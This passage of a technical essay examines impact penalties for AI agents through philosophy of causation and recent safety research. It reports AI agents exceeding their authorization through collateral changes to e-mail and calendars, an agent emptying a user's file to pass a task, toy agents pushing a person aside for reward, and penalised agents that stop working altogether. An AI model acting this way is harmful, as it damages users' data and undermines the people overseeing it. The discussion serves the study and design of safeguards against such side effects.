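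The same problem arises in a philosophical example where a dog barks in the distance while Billy and Suzy throw rocks at a window, and the sound imperceptibly changes how the glass breaks. Lewis considered it absurd to call the bark a cause, and used the case against the proposal that a slightly different breaking would be a different event. McDonnell thinks philosophers have conflated *making a contribution* with *making the difference*. The bark contributes to the breaking, but it doesn't make the difference people care about, between a broken window and an intact one. He applies the distinction to a firing squad of eight whose bullets would each have been fatal. Every member contributes to the death, but no single member makes the difference between life and death.

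A production-based penalty is meant to count contributions, so it should penalize all eight, but it also needs to exclude the bark. The designer can do both by multiplying each traced amount by a sensitivity, the percentage change in the outcome for each 1% change in the feature. In case A, the sensitivity of the vase's speed to the cart's speed is 1, because the vase always leaves at 1.6 times the cart's speed. The sensitivity of the black ball's speed to the chalk's mass is about three millionths.

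All of this brings counterfactuals back into the penalty, because none of the altered runs happened. They are smaller departures from the facts than an inaction baseline, because the designer has to change only one feature of a chain that the log already contains. Even so, the test has blind spots:

- A button pressed 1% harder produces the same stroke of the press, so the program has to vary the time of the push, or go as far as leaving it out.
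- Hall's Smart Rock would make the bottle shatter in exactly the same way however Suzy's throw varied, so her throw would appear to have no influence.
- In a chaotic system, every alteration eventually changes every detail, and the test no longer distinguishes anything.

### Effects that pass through other agents

Where a chain runs through people or other software agents, a designer may want to separate the part of an effect that takes each route. *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with a lecturer deciding whether to put a lecture online, which affects students' test results both directly and by changing attendance. Suppose the average score is 70, online access alone would raise it by 4 points, and the fall in attendance would lower it by 6, so the total effect is a loss of 2 points. To isolate the effect through attendance, imagine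 that the lecture stays offline but attendance falls to what it would have been with the lecture online. The average would then be 64.

*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) uses this kind of calculation to train agents. The paper is concerned with *delicate* state, its term for parts of the environment that are easy to manipulate and hard to write a suitable reward for, such as a person's political beliefs. A path-specific objective rewards the agent only for effects that don't pass through the delicate state. The program calculates the reward as though that state had developed as it would have under some default action.

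In the simplest example of a path-specific objective, an agent wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way earns 1 point and the short way earns 10, but a person is standing on the short path. The agent can push the person into a river, which earns no points but clears the short way. An ordinary agent pushes the person and collects 10 points. With the path-specific objective, the program calculates each reward as if the person were still on the path, so the short way is worth nothing and the agent goes the long way. If the person falls into the river by accident, the agent takes the short way, because it responds to the person's position but has no reason to change that position.

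This removes the agent's motive to push the person into the river on purpose, but it adds no penalty, so the agent has no reason to take care not to. Farquhar and colleagues say that side effects can remain, and their second experiment shows this. They simulated a system that recommends articles to users who become more interested in whatever they see, and treated the users' preferences as delicate. The objective slowed the drift in preferences without much loss of accuracy, but didn't stop it. Even random recommendations caused some drift. An impact penalty could cover the remaining side effects, using the same calculation to leave out effects that travel along permitted routes.

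Experiments alone can identify these quantities only for effects within a single time step. Over longer periods, one variable can lie both on a route that counts and on one that doesn't, so designers need a simulator or further assumptions.

Routes through other decision-makers are harder still, because each one reacts to the others. Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues (2023), in *Agent-Specific Effects*, study an AI system that recommends treatments for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and a clinician who can override it. After a treatment fails, they ask how much a different recommendation would have helped *by way of the clinician*. Their method compares three versions of events:

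1. The AI makes the alternative recommendation, and everyone responds naturally.
2. The AI makes its actual recommendation, and events unfold as they did.
3. The AI makes its actual recommendation and keeps to its actual later ones, but the clinician acts as in the first version.

The clinician-specific effect is the difference in outcome between the third version and the second. A path-specific effect uses only two versions, and Triantafyllou and colleagues show that it can mislead. One form is always zero for a clinician who looks only at the patient and ignores the AI, even though the recommendation could still change the patient's condition and therefore the clinician's later choices. Another form can be positive for a clinician who never overrides the AI.

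In their sepsis simulations, the clinician-specific effect fell as the clinician's trust in the AI rose, and reached zero at complete trust. They examined changes to the AI's actions that would have raised the chance of a good outcome by at least 80 percentage points. With trust set at 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1, close to 40% of these changes had a clinician-specific effect above 0.75. The estimates depend on an assumption about how chance enters each variable, and observed data can't refute that assumption. In a simpler test where they knew the true answer, a wrong assumption sometimes caused large errors. The sepsis results, however, changed little when they tried five alternative assumptions.

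Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making*, work through one failed treatment in this simulator. At step 10 the clinician followed the AI's recommendation of mechanical ventilation. Had the clinician overridden it and given vasopressors, which raise blood pressure, the treatment would have succeeded with a probability of 82%. They divide that figure as follows:

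| Route from step 10 to the outcome | Effect | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Later actions of the clinician and the AI | 0.374 | 45.6% |
| Changes in the patient's condition | 0.446 | 54.4% |
| Total | 0.82 | 100% |

The second row is what would be lost if everyone acted as they would have after the override, but the patient's condition didn't respond to the override. With this definition, the two parts always add up to the total. The row doesn't show what the new treatment would have achieved if all later actions had stayed the same.

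A penalty that stopped at other agents' choices could not drop all of the 0.374, because some of it passes through the clinician's own later decisions. The paper divides the 0.374 between the clinician and the AI using the Shapley value, a formula from game theory that averages each participant's contribution over every order in which the participants could join. The designer can then count the share that runs through the penalized agent's own later actions and leave out the rest.

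## Handling absences and removed barriers

A stopping rule can only shorten a chain that starts with something the agent transmits. In two of the storeroom incidents, no such chain reaches the vase. In case C, the robot lifts a barrier out of a rolling cart's path, and in case D, it stands by while the cart hits the vase. Suppose the robot lifts the 3 kg barrier one metre, and the cart strikes the vase in the same elastic collision as in case A.

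| Transfer | Case C | Case D |
|---|---|---|
| Robot to barrier | 29.4 J | 0 |
| Robot to cart | 0 | 0 |
| Robot to vase | 0 | 0 |
| Cart to vase | 0.64 J | 0.64 J |

A penalty computed only from the trace adds nothing for the vase in either case. Many people would accept that in case D, but it is harder to accept in case C, because the vase would have survived if the robot had left the barrier alone. The robot does get a penalty for moving the barrier, but it would get the same penalty for lifting it in an empty aisle.

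### Dependence without a connection

Case C is double prevention, as when a fighter pilot shoots down a plane that would have stopped a distant bomber, and the bombing goes ahead. No chain of events connects the shot to the bombing. Hall argues that if this kind of dependence counted as causation, even the laws of elastic collisions would allow action at a distance, since one collision can prevent a second that would have prevented a third.

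Some philosophers reply that the attacker's failures to approach, aim and fire fill the gap. Hall answers that these failures, if they are anywhere, are where the attacker would have flown. That may not even be along the bomber's actual route, since she might have swerved to escape him.

Hall's argument about intrinsicness matters more for a penalty. He keeps the dogfight and the bomber's flight the same and changes only the surroundings. In one version, a bomb under the attacker's seat would have killed him seconds later anyway. In another, the attacker's base would have ordered him home. In both versions, the bombing no longer depends on the pilot's shot.

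The same thing can happen in the storeroom if the barrier is solid steel in one building and painted tissue paper in another. The robot lifts it before the cart arrives, so nothing tests its strength. The logs of motion and contact are the same in both buildings, so no score computed from them can distinguish the two cases, even though lifting the barrier determined what happened to the vase only in the building with the steel barrier.

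### Triggers that remove something

Double prevention matters more if it is common, as the philosopher Jonathan Schaffer argues it is. In a passage that Illari quotes, he describes how a gun fires. Pulling the trigger moves a catch, called the sear, out of the path of a spring. The spring then uncoils and sets off the gunpowder. The finger only removes what was holding the spring back. It doesn't push the spring or supply any of the energy that drives the bullet. A bullet through the heart kills in a similar way, by stopping the flow of oxygen to the brain.

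Illari adds examples from biology. A cell stops making the enzyme lactase when no lactose reaches it, and calcium flows into a cell once a magnesium block is gone. A process theory that excludes all such cases excludes much of what scientists call causation.

A penalty based on energy transfers would therefore be almost zero when a robot fires a gun. A log of yes-or-no tags might work better, because the sear rubs against the spring as it slides away, and the tag could spread through that contact. Tags don't help in case C, because the barrier never touches the cart. Software agents also remove barriers, for example when they delete a firewall rule, turn off an alarm or release a lock.

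### Dowe's definition as a procedure

Dowe denies that preventions and omissions are causes. He calls them *quasi-causation*, which he defines by what would have caused what. According to his definition in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, A prevented B if A occurred, B did not, and some event x meets two conditions:

- A causal interaction took place between A and the process due to x.
- If A had not occurred, x would have caused B.

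For example, bumping a billiard table prevents a ball from dropping into a pocket if the bump changes the ball's path and the ball would otherwise have gone in. A program can test for this as follows:

1. Search the log for an interaction between the agent's act and some process.
2. Rerun the simulation from that moment without the act.
3. Trace the rerun. If the process causes an event there that didn't happen in the actual run, the act prevented the event.

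Case C needs one more link because lifting the barrier prevented a collision that would have saved the vase, the one between the cart and the barrier. The program finds the robot's contact with the barrier in the log and reruns the simulation without the lift. In the rerun, the barrier stops the cart and the vase stays whole. One rerun is enough because the actual run already shows what the cart does when nothing stops it.

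The program needs another rerun when a backup would have removed the barrier anyway. Suppose a worker would have lifted it a second later if the robot hadn't. The vase then breaks in the rerun too, so the robot isn't responsible under the simple test. Dowe adds a clause under which A still counts as a preventer if something else would have prevented B in its place. To apply this clause, the program has to run the simulation once more, with neither the robot's lift nor the worker's.

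Dowe's definition of omission reverses the comparison. The absence of A quasi-caused B if some x caused B, and A would have prevented B by interacting with x. In case D, the log shows that the cart broke the vase. The program then has to test actions the robot could have taken, such as putting an arm in the cart's way.

| What the program checks | Extra simulations |
|---|---|
| Whether lifting the barrier let the cart through | 1 |
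| The same, with one worker who would have lifted it anyway | 2 |
| The same, with ten possible backups in every combination | 1,024 |
| Whether the robot could have stopped the cart in case D, trying 50 movements at each of 30 steps | 1,500 |

The last figure covers only single movements, and stopping a cart probably takes several in a row.

Even one rerun per act takes a lot of computation. If training takes a million steps and each rerun covers 100 steps, the program has to simulate 100 million extra steps. Dowe's requirement of an actual interaction reduces this number. If the robot touches a movable object in only 2% of its steps, the program can skip the other reruns and simulate only 2 million extra steps.

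The rerun without the act is an inaction baseline, which a production-based penalty was supposed to make unnecessary. Its role here is smaller, because the program uses it only for processes connected to something the agent touched. Dowe's test still excludes a plant toppled by wind if the robot never interacted with the wind, the plant or anything that sheltered it.

### Schaffer's criticisms

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports two of Schaffer's criticisms of this account. One is that Dowe's theory covers only causation in the actual world, while quasi-causation depends on what would cause what in other possible worlds. On Lewis's influential account of counterfactuals, our conservation laws would probably fail in those worlds, so a theory based on conserved quantities couldn't identify causes there. Dowe lets the reader choose a theory of counterfactuals, which the encyclopedia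 considers unsatisfactory.

A designer can largely avoid this problem by changing only the robot's motor command. The simulator then computes the rerun with its usual laws, so momentum still balances at every contact. If the designer deletes a moving robot from the scene, its momentum disappears, and the trace of the rerun starts with an error.

Schaffer also criticizes how Dowe uses the word "causation". Dowe says people confuse quasi-causation with causation because the two play similar roles in explanation, decisions and inference. Schaffer replies that if quasi-causation does everything people want from causation, it deserves the name more than what Dowe calls causation. Dowe appeals to an intuition that the two differ, but Schaffer disputes that intuition.

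A designer has to decide whether lifting the barrier should carry the same penalty as pushing the cart, but doesn't have to settle what to call the relation. If the penalties should always be the same, a separate trace of transfers adds little except in cases with a backup cause, such as the cat that would have broken the glass anyway. The trace is more useful if the designer wants a lower penalty for removed barriers, or none for omissions.

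### Information in an absence

Illari objects to treating absences as an add-on, since scientists routinely cite them as causes. She proposes that information can be transmitted even across a gap in space and time. Suppose Billy will meet Suzy for lunch at 2 p.m. unless he phones by noon to cancel. If the phone hasn't rung by noon, Suzy knows to go to lunch, although nothing has travelled from Billy to her. A string of ones and zeros can likewise consist of signals and the absence of signals.

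Silence can be informative, but the amount of information depends on how likely a call was, even though none was made. If Billy calls only to cancel, and cancels one lunch in ten, his silence carries log₂(1/0.9) = 0.15 bits and a call would carry log₂(1/0.1) = 3.3 bits. If he never cancels, his silence carries no information.

Such a score can have perverse results when used as a penalty. Suppose a robot steps in front of the cart 99 times out of 100, and the vase breaks only when it doesn't. The one time it doesn't step in, its inaction carries log₂ 100 ≈ 6.6 bits about the vase. If a robot never steps in, its inaction carries 0 bits, so it could let every vase break without penalty. The designer could give every possible action the same probability, as Seitzer and colleagues did for causal action influence, but the score would then measure what the robot could have done.

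Illari also defers to accounts of difference-making on which absences are relevant. Her proposal explains how an absence can be part of a causal link, but doesn't provide a way to find the relevant absences in a log.

In software, a tracker can sometimes detect removed barriers, because programs check whether things exist. Suppose a nightly job sends 1,000 invoices unless it finds a file named `hold`, and the agent deletes that file. A designer can have the tracker leave a tag where the file used to be. When the job looks for the file, it reads the tag, and the tracker can attribute the invoices to the agent without rerunning the job. If the agent merely fails to create the file, there is no tag because the agent has written nothing.

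The physical equivalent is to tag the space the barrier used to occupy and penalize the robot for whatever passes through it. This would catch case C using only the actual run. But the tag doesn't record whether the barrier would have stopped anything, so the robot would also be penalized for lifting the tissue-paper barrier, and a robot that opened a door in the morning would be penalized for everyone who walked through it that day.

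### The theorem on factual objectives

Machine-learning researchers have proved a general result about penalties that use only what actually happened. Richens, Beard and Thompson, in *Counterfactual harm* (2022), define harm by comparison with a default action, such as giving a patient no treatment. The harm of an action a is the expected amount by which the person would have been better off under the default action ā:

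h(a, x, y) = Σ_y* P(Y_ā = y* | a, x, y) max{0, U(ā, x, y*) − U(a, x, y)}

Here x is the context, y is the actual outcome, y* is an outcome the default action might have had, and U is the person's utility. The maximum prevents outcomes in which the default would have been worse from cancelling the harm.

Their example is a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the rest, half of whom recover anyway, so 80% survive. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills 20%. The survival rates are equal, but half of the patients treatment 2 kills would have recovered without it. Treatment 2's expected harm is therefore 0.1 deaths per patient, while treatment 1's is zero.

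A *factual objective* is the expected value of some function J(a, x, y) of the action, context and outcome. Richens and colleagues call an action strictly harmful if another action has at least as much expected utility and less expected harm. They call an objective strictly harmful if maximizing it can lead to such an action. They prove that for any factual objective, some change in the environment makes the objective strictly harmful, even if the agent retrains after the change.

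The proof relies on environments that produce the same data but differ in harm. For example, suppose half of patients survive with a drug and half survive without it. The drug might do nothing, or it might save everyone who would have died and kill everyone who would have survived. The survival rates are the same, but the expected harm is zero in the first case and one half in the second. Richens and colleagues can adjust this hidden pattern to raise or lower an action's harm without changing the statistics that a factual objective uses. The objective therefore ranks the actions as before, even when their ranking by harm has changed.

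Whether this applies to a trace penalty depends on the theorem's assumptions.

| Assumption | Penalty computed from a trace |
|---|---|
| The objective uses only the actual action, context and outcome | Holds if the outcome includes the full log |
| One agent takes one action | Holds only if the designer treats a whole plan as one action |
| Nothing unobserved influences both the action and the outcome | Holds if the log contains everything the robot reacts to |
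| No action is better than another regardless of the outcome (for the default and two others) | Holds if the vase could survive or break under each action, and its fate matters most |
| The environment can change how actions lead to outcomes | Holds if the robot may move to a new building |
| Harm means doing worse than under the default action | Disputed by anyone who defines harm through production |

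The first assumption also covers penalties computed from a trace, because the outcome in the theorem can consist of many variables. A trace contains much more than "the patient died". For example, a log of what happened inside the body could distinguish a death from poisoning by treatment 2 from a death from the disease. The designer can include every line of that log in the outcome, so the penalty is still a function of a, x and y, and the theorem applies. The steel and tissue-paper barriers are a simple example of the problem, since a penalty of zero for lifting a barrier is right in one building and wrong in the other, although the record of the lift is the same.

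The last assumption limits what the theorem proves. If the robot breaks the glass just before the cat would have, the total harm under this definition is zero. A trace penalty still applies to the robot, and a supporter of the production view of causation would say that it should. The theorem therefore shows that a trace can't reliably measure counterfactual harm, but not that it fails to measure what an agent produced.

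The theorem also seems not to apply to factual objectives that always make the default action best. The default action causes no harm by definition, so such an objective can never be strictly harmful. If the default is to do nothing, a trace penalty with a very large weight λ might have this effect, but it would also make the robot useless.

The theorem doesn't apply to Dowe's procedure, because the rerun uses a model of the environment as well as the log. Richens and colleagues also use a model to compute U − λh, which has the same form as an impact penalty. They tested it on a statistical model of how patients respond to doses of the drug aripiprazole. Setting λ to 100 lowered the best dose from 19.3 to 17.3 mg a day. They found that a lower dose could reduce expected harm by 90% and average benefit by only 2%. The test covered one decision with one measured outcome, so it doesn't show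 how well a robot could predict what would have happened in a crowded storeroom.

### Choosing the default

Hall points out that an event depends on a great many omissions. His typing depends on a meteorite not having hit his house and on the President not having walked in to interrupt him. If the designer penalized the robot for everything it could have prevented, the robot would have a reason to watch every cart, close every window and stop workers from carrying anything fragile. This is clinginess again, but worse, because the robot would be held responsible for accidents it had no part in.

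An appendix to *Counterfactual harm* suggests a narrower approach. In its example, Alice doesn't give Bob golf clubs he would have liked. If the default is that she gives him nothing, she hasn't harmed him. But if Alice is a clerk in a golf shop and Bob has already paid, the default is that she hands over the clubs, so she harms him by keeping them. For case D, a designer can similarly treat standing by as the robot's default unless somebody has assigned it to guard the vases.

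*A Causal Analysis of Harm* (2022) offers a rival definition that uses a default *utility* instead of a default action. As Richens and colleagues describe its simplest form, an action is harmful if it leaves the person below the default utility and the agent could have done better. If the default is the utility of an intact vase, the robot in case D causes harm when it stands by, even if guarding vases isn't its job. To avoid this, the designer would have to lower the default utility for every accident that isn't the robot's responsibility. A default action is easier to specify, because it describes what the robot should do rather than how everything around it should turn out.

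The default also has to cover actions already in progress. Suppose the robot is holding a cart on a ramp and lets go. Letting go transfers nothing to the cart, which gravity then pulls down the ramp. If "doing nothing" means switching off the motors, the robot also lets go in the rerun, so there is no difference to detect. If it means continuing the current action, the robot keeps its grip in the rerun, and the comparison shows that letting go released the cart. The second definition is safer for a robot that holds things back.

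### Charging for removed barriers

A designer can combine the trace with a limited rerun in a hybrid rule:

r_t − λ Σ_i w_i [m_i(t) + κ b_i(t)]

The new term b_i(t) is the amount of the conserved quantity that reaches object i through a process the agent released by removing a barrier. The designer sets κ between 0 and 1, depending on how serious they consider allowing an effect compared with producing it. In case C, b is the 0.64 joules that the cart gives the vase. The program adds this term only if the log shows that the robot acted on the barrier and a rerun shows that the barrier would have stopped the cart. The next table shows whether each method penalizes the robot for the damaged object.

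| Incident | Pure trace | Inaction baseline | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| The robot lifts a steel barrier (case C) | No | Yes | Yes |
| The robot lifts a tissue-paper barrier | No | No | No |
| The robot lifts a steel barrier that a worker was about to lift | No | No | Only with a second rerun |
| The robot stands by (case D) | No | No | No |
| The robot pushes a cart into a vase that another cart was about to break | Yes | No | Yes |
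| Wind topples a plant in the actual run but not in the rerun | No | Yes | No |

The worker in the third row raises the question of whether a rerun should hold other people's behavior fixed. *Counterfactual harm* treats this question in detail, using two stories. In the first, Alice steals $1 from Bob, which stops Eve from stealing $2. In the second, Alice shoots Bob painlessly because Eve is about to torture him to death and Alice can't stop her. The two stories have the same causal diagram, yet people tend to say that Alice harmed Bob only in the first. Richens and colleagues get this result by holding Eve's behavior fixed in the first story and letting it change in the second, and they conclude that no single formula fits both. A designer who orders the second rerun holds the other person's behavior fixed, as in the first story, and so penalizes the robot for removing the barrier even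 if somebody else would have removed it.

The hybrid rule can also wrongly penalize the robot for removing a barrier it put up itself. Suppose the robot blocks an aisle at 9:00 to mop the floor, reopens it at 10:00, and a cart rolls through at 10:01 and hits the vase. In a rerun from 10:00 with the barrier left in place, the cart is stopped, so the rule penalizes the robot. But the vase would also have broken if the robot had never blocked the aisle. The penalty would give the robot a reason to leave its barriers up forever, or not to mop at all. In a similar example from Hall, an alarm clock wakes an enemy pilot, who sets out and is shot down before he can reach the bomber. The bombing depends on the shooting, and the shooting on the alarm, but the alarm did nothing to help the bombing. The designer can fix the mopping case by starting the rerun at 9:00, so that putting up the barrier and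 removing it count as one act.

The hybrid rule is only as accurate as its simulator. If the simulator models a steel barrier as tissue paper, the robot can lift the barrier without a penalty. For barriers whose failure would be serious, such as guard rails, locks and firewall rules, the designer can skip the rerun and apply a fixed penalty to every removal. This would penalize some harmless removals, but only of barriers on the designer's list.

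Omissions need no such list unless somebody has given the robot a duty. Without a penalty for omissions, a robot that could easily stop the cart loses nothing by letting it hit the vase. But penalizing omissions would give the robot a reason to interfere in everything within its reach. For most storerooms, it makes more sense to penalize the removal of barriers, leave case D unpenalized, and assign the robot to guard anything too valuable to lose.

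## Training with the penalty and testing it

To train an agent with the penalty, a designer has to decide when the agent should lose points for delayed effects, and how many. In case A, the robot pushes the cart, which reaches the vase some time later. In case E, the nightly job copies the edited line hours after the agent has finished.

### When the agent loses the points

The simplest method is to subtract each transfer from the reward at the step when it happens. But most reinforcement-learning methods discount later rewards, so later effects count for less. With a discount factor of 0.99 per step and ten steps a second, a collision three seconds after the push counts for 74% of its full penalty, and one an hour later counts for practically nothing. The discount therefore acts as a stopping rule, even if the designer didn't intend it to.

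Subtracting the total penalty at the end of the episode treats early and late effects alike, but the training method then has to determine which of several hundred actions led to them. Tags make this easier because they record the time step of each action, so the program can wait until the episode is over and then subtract each amount at the step of the action that led to it. The episode must be long enough for the effects to occur, so the simulation for case E has to include the nightly job.

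Developers often train language-model agents by having the model attempt the same task several times, then making attempts with above-average rewards more likely and the others less likely. If every attempt fails, or every attempt succeeds, the rewards are equal and the model learns nothing. Li and Shi (2026), in *RLVP*, point out that penalizing individual actions can make the rewards differ. For example, if four failed attempts incur penalties of 0, 1, 3 and 0, their average reward is −1. Training then favors the two attempts without a penalty, which is a problem if the agent did nothing in them.

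Li and Shi apply each penalty to the words the model used to issue the offending action. On a set of simulated file tasks, the agent needed twice as many episodes to reach the target success rate when they merged these penalties into one reward for the whole attempt. Their penalties come from fixed rules that a program can check as soon as the model acts. A trace score isn't complete until the action's effects have happened, so it slows training more.

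### How large λ should be

Suppose a robot earns 20 points for delivering a cart by the short route and 19 by the long one, which takes more time. Either way, it transmits 4 kg·m/s to the cart, to start it and stop it. On the short route its elbow also gives a vase 0.8 kg·m/s. If every object has a weight of 1, the robot's total reward depends on λ as follows:

| λ | Short route | Long route | Doing nothing | Best choice |
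|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15.2 | 15 | 0 | Short route, hitting the vase |
| 3 | 5.6 | 7 | 0 | Long route |
| 6 | −8.8 | −5 | 0 | Doing nothing |

The penalty works only if λ is between 1.25 and 4.75 points per kg·m/s. If the elbow gave the vase only 0.08 kg·m/s, λ would have to exceed 12.5 to make the long route worthwhile, but above 4.75 the robot would stop delivering carts, so no single λ would work. The designer would have to give the vase a higher weight or exempt the 4 kg·m/s that the task needs.

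The designer doesn't know these numbers in advance, so they have to train agents with several values of λ. The range that works for one building may not work for the next, where the vases may be lighter or the detours longer.

### The inaction trap

Li and Shi call the last row of the table the *inaction trap*. They demonstrated it with a 30-billion-parameter model that wrote mathematical proofs in Lean, a language in which a program can check every step. One version received only a penalty for each step the checker rejected, with no reward for finishing a proof. Its success rate fell to about zero in all three training runs, since a model that attempts nothing incurs no penalty. Adding a credit for progress fixed this in one run out of three.

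The same paper contains a more encouraging result on TerminalBench, where an agent works by typing commands into a real computer system. Li and Shi trained a 4-billion-parameter model with two reward schemes, five times with each. One rewarded only completing the task, and the other also deducted points for destructive actions, such as deleting a directory tree or dropping a database. The penalty cut violations from 3.71 to 0.66 per episode. Productive actions rose from about 4 to about 13 per episode, so the agent didn't reduce violations by becoming passive.

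The success rate was 0.122 without the penalty and 0.097 with it, a difference smaller than the variation between runs. Both rates are too low to show how much the penalty would reduce the performance of an agent that is good at the task. The penalty was also based on a list of forbidden actions, not on a measure of traced effects. Such a list would probably not penalize the edit in case E, because changing a line in a configuration file isn't destructive in itself.

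Li works for Pine AI, a company whose agent makes phone calls for customers. According to the paper's acknowledgements, a coding agent ran the experiments and wrote the paper while the two researchers directed and reviewed its work by voice. Both facts are reasons to want an independent replication.

Li and Shi recommend pairing each penalty with a credit for the compliant action, and showing the agent a few examples of compliant behavior early in training. The examples should also work with an impact penalty, but the credit needs careful design, because a robot that earned points for putting a barrier back could repeatedly lift and replace it to earn more. They also recommend phasing out the penalties once the agent complies reliably. That is risky for an impact penalty, because if training continues without the penalty, the agent again has no reason to go around the vase.

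### Penalizing changes to everything but the target

Colaço Carr, Sun and Allen (2025), in *Focused Skill Discovery*, applied a penalty before the agent had any task. The agent first learned *skills*, short routines that it could later combine. Each skill had one target variable, such as the number of berries collected, and the agent earned a reward for controlling it. The agent lost points if any other variable differed between the start and end of the skill. The researchers scaled each variable by its range so that a variable with many possible values didn't dominate.

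The tests used three small grid worlds. In one, the agent collects resources among plants that die if it walks over them. In another, it has to cross mud to reach a treasure and then leaves muddy tracks. When the agents later learned a task, their reward sometimes left out the plants or the tracks. In those cases, only agents with focused skills, which were trained with the penalty, still did well when the damage was counted. Without the penalty (λ = 0), the agents could not do the mud task. Performance generally improved as λ increased, but dropped slightly when λ was too large.

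These results show that an agent can learn to avoid side effects that its task reward doesn't cover. But only the agent changes anything in these worlds, so the results leave open whether a trace would work better than a comparison of states. Krakovna and colleagues' sushi world, where the conveyor belt moves too, would be a better test.

### Adjusting λ while the agent works

*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* presents a way to avoid choosing λ in advance. The agent proposes several actions and scores how useful each would be. A group of overseers, which can be weaker models, also scores them. An action's penalty Δ is the total difference between its scores and those of a safe default action. The program picks the action with the highest usefulness minus λΔ, observes the loss ℓ (a number from 0 to 1), and updates λ:

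λ_{t+1} = λ_t + η(ℓ_t − α)

Here α is the loss rate that the designer will tolerate, and η sets how fast λ changes. With α = 0.05 and η = 0.1, a loss of 1 raises λ by 0.095 and each step without a loss lowers it by 0.005, so it takes 19 such steps to cancel the increase.

The researchers tried this on MACHIAVELLI, a set of text-based adventure games in which players can gain by lying, stealing or hurting people. Claude Sonnet 4.5 played, and five copies of the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 acted as overseers. The table gives averages for one game over ten runs of 100 steps.

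| Setting | Violations | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Always the safest action | 0% | 35.0 |
| α = 0.05 | 6.2% | 39.5 |
| α = 0.10 | 10.9% | 49.0 |
| α = 0.15 | 12.7% | 55.5 |
| No penalty | 21.5% | 54.0 |

In this game, caution reduced the player's reward only a little. In a second game, setting α to 0.10 cut violations from 30.0% to 8.2%, but reduced the reward from 435 to 332. Sonnet labeled which actions were violations, and its labels controlled λ. The experiment therefore shows that the method can hold a measured violation rate near a target, but provides less evidence about whether the labels were right.

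A grid-world test compared the method with attainable utility preservation at a fixed λ. The agent had to cross a field that was full of animals in summer and nearly empty in winter. The adjustable agent earned a reward of 70, compared with 62 for the fixed one, at almost the same rate of harmful steps (22.9% against 22.5%). In sample runs from each season, it harmed fewer animals in summer (61 against 88) but more in winter (55 against 19), because it moved around more when the risk was low. The paper defends this as the right trade-off, although the adjustable agent harmed slightly more animals across the two runs. The agent's loss recorded only whether a step did any harm, not how much.

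A designer could replace Δ with a trace score, but triggers would then require a large λ. The paper proves that a λ of B/κ is enough to prevent losses, where B is the most usefulness the agent can gain over the default action and κ is the smallest penalty of any harmful action. If pressing the button in case B is worth 1 point, B/κ is again 500 points per joule. If λ starts at zero and rises by 0.095 per accident, it would reach that value only after more than 5,000 accidents. No value of λ can prevent a harmful action that has no trace.

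The method also needs someone to observe the damage. If ℓ were the trace score itself, λ would rise and fall with the trace, whether or not anything broke. According to the paper, controlling a long-run rate does not suit extremely rare catastrophes. Since the method adjusts λ only while the agent chooses actions, these experiments don't show what an agent would learn to do if trained with the penalty.

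### Tests of side effects

Researchers have tested impact penalties in toy worlds since at least 2017, when *AI Safety Gridworlds* included a puzzle with a box. The agent's shortest route to its goal pushes the box into a corner, where it stays for good. A slightly longer route leaves the box where the agent can still move it.

In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Victoria Krakovna said she ran such tests to check that her measure matched her intuitions in specific cases. The host, Daniel Filan, said he had once predicted by reasoning alone what her measure would do in an example, and later found he was wrong. Krakovna also warned that toy worlds have quirks. In the sushi world, a penalty for making the starting state unreachable doesn't lead the agent to take the dish, but only because the agent can't return to the starting state whatever it does.

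In the box puzzle, a production-based penalty gives the agent no reason to avoid the corner if both routes need one push of the same strength, because the agent transmits the same momentum and energy to the box either way. The designer would have to add a term for how hard each change is to undo, which is what relative reachability measures.

SafeLife, from the Partnership on AI, has larger, randomly generated worlds. The agent earns points for making some patterns of cells and destroying others, and the test is whether it leaves unrelated green patterns alone. Attainable utility preservation did well there with a single, randomly generated auxiliary goal. Tags would work poorly because each cell's next state depends on its eight neighbours, as in Conway's Game of Life, on which SafeLife is based. A tracker that copies tags to every cell computed from a tagged one would spread them from one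 cell to 1,681 cells in 20 steps, even if most of those cells stayed the same.

Newer tests use office software and command lines. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) presents 201 tasks involving e-mail, calendars and support tickets. Each task lists the changes the user has authorized, and a program compares the agent's logged changes with that list. If the user asks to cancel one meeting and the agent cancels the whole series, the extra cancellations count as collateral damage. This check resembles a trace score with permitted routes, because it depends only on what the agent did in the actual run. But it covers only the agent's own changes and doesn't measure how much harm they do.

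Eleven models, most of them since superseded, made unauthorized changes in 15.2% of runs. GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek V3.2 completed nearly the same share of tasks (88.1% and 87.6%) but caused collateral damage at rates of 7.5% and 23.9%. The rate was highest, at 38.8%, when the request was ambiguous and the agent should have asked before acting.

*VeriHarm-Bench* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tests for harm directly. Each of its 150 coding tasks has one hidden program that checks whether the agent did what the user asked and another that checks for a specific kind of damage. In one task, a user wants a script that adds one file to another and can run again without adding the same text twice. An agent did this by emptying the second file. On average, four recent agents completed 95% of the tasks, but only 37% without causing the damage. The researchers chose tasks on which weaker agents had caused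 harm, so these figures don't show how often agents cause harm in ordinary use.

The emptied file can also be used to test a trace score. If the designer counts tagged bytes, the score is zero because the agent left none in the file. If the designer instead counted the files the agent changed, the score would include the deletion.

*Overeager Coding Agents* (2026) measures out-of-scope actions on benign tasks, and *Finding Side-Effect Loopholes in AppWorld and WorkArena Verifiers* (2026) covers side effects that the two benchmarks' checkers can miss.

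### Checking the detector

Before training, the designer should measure how often the trace is wrong. In a physical simulator, the physics engine's log provides the right answers, so the designer can use it to score a detector that will later work from camera images. For software, the designer can write small programs with known flows, including branches that copy a setting without its tag.

The share of a detector's reports that are false depends heavily on how rare real effects are. Seitzer and colleagues' randomly moving robot had influence over the object in only 3.3% of steps. At that rate, a detector that catches 90% of the real cases and raises a false alarm on 5% of the other steps would produce about 30 correct reports and 48 false ones per 1,000 steps. The designer should also repeat the check on data from the trained agent, which will visit different situations from an untrained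 one.

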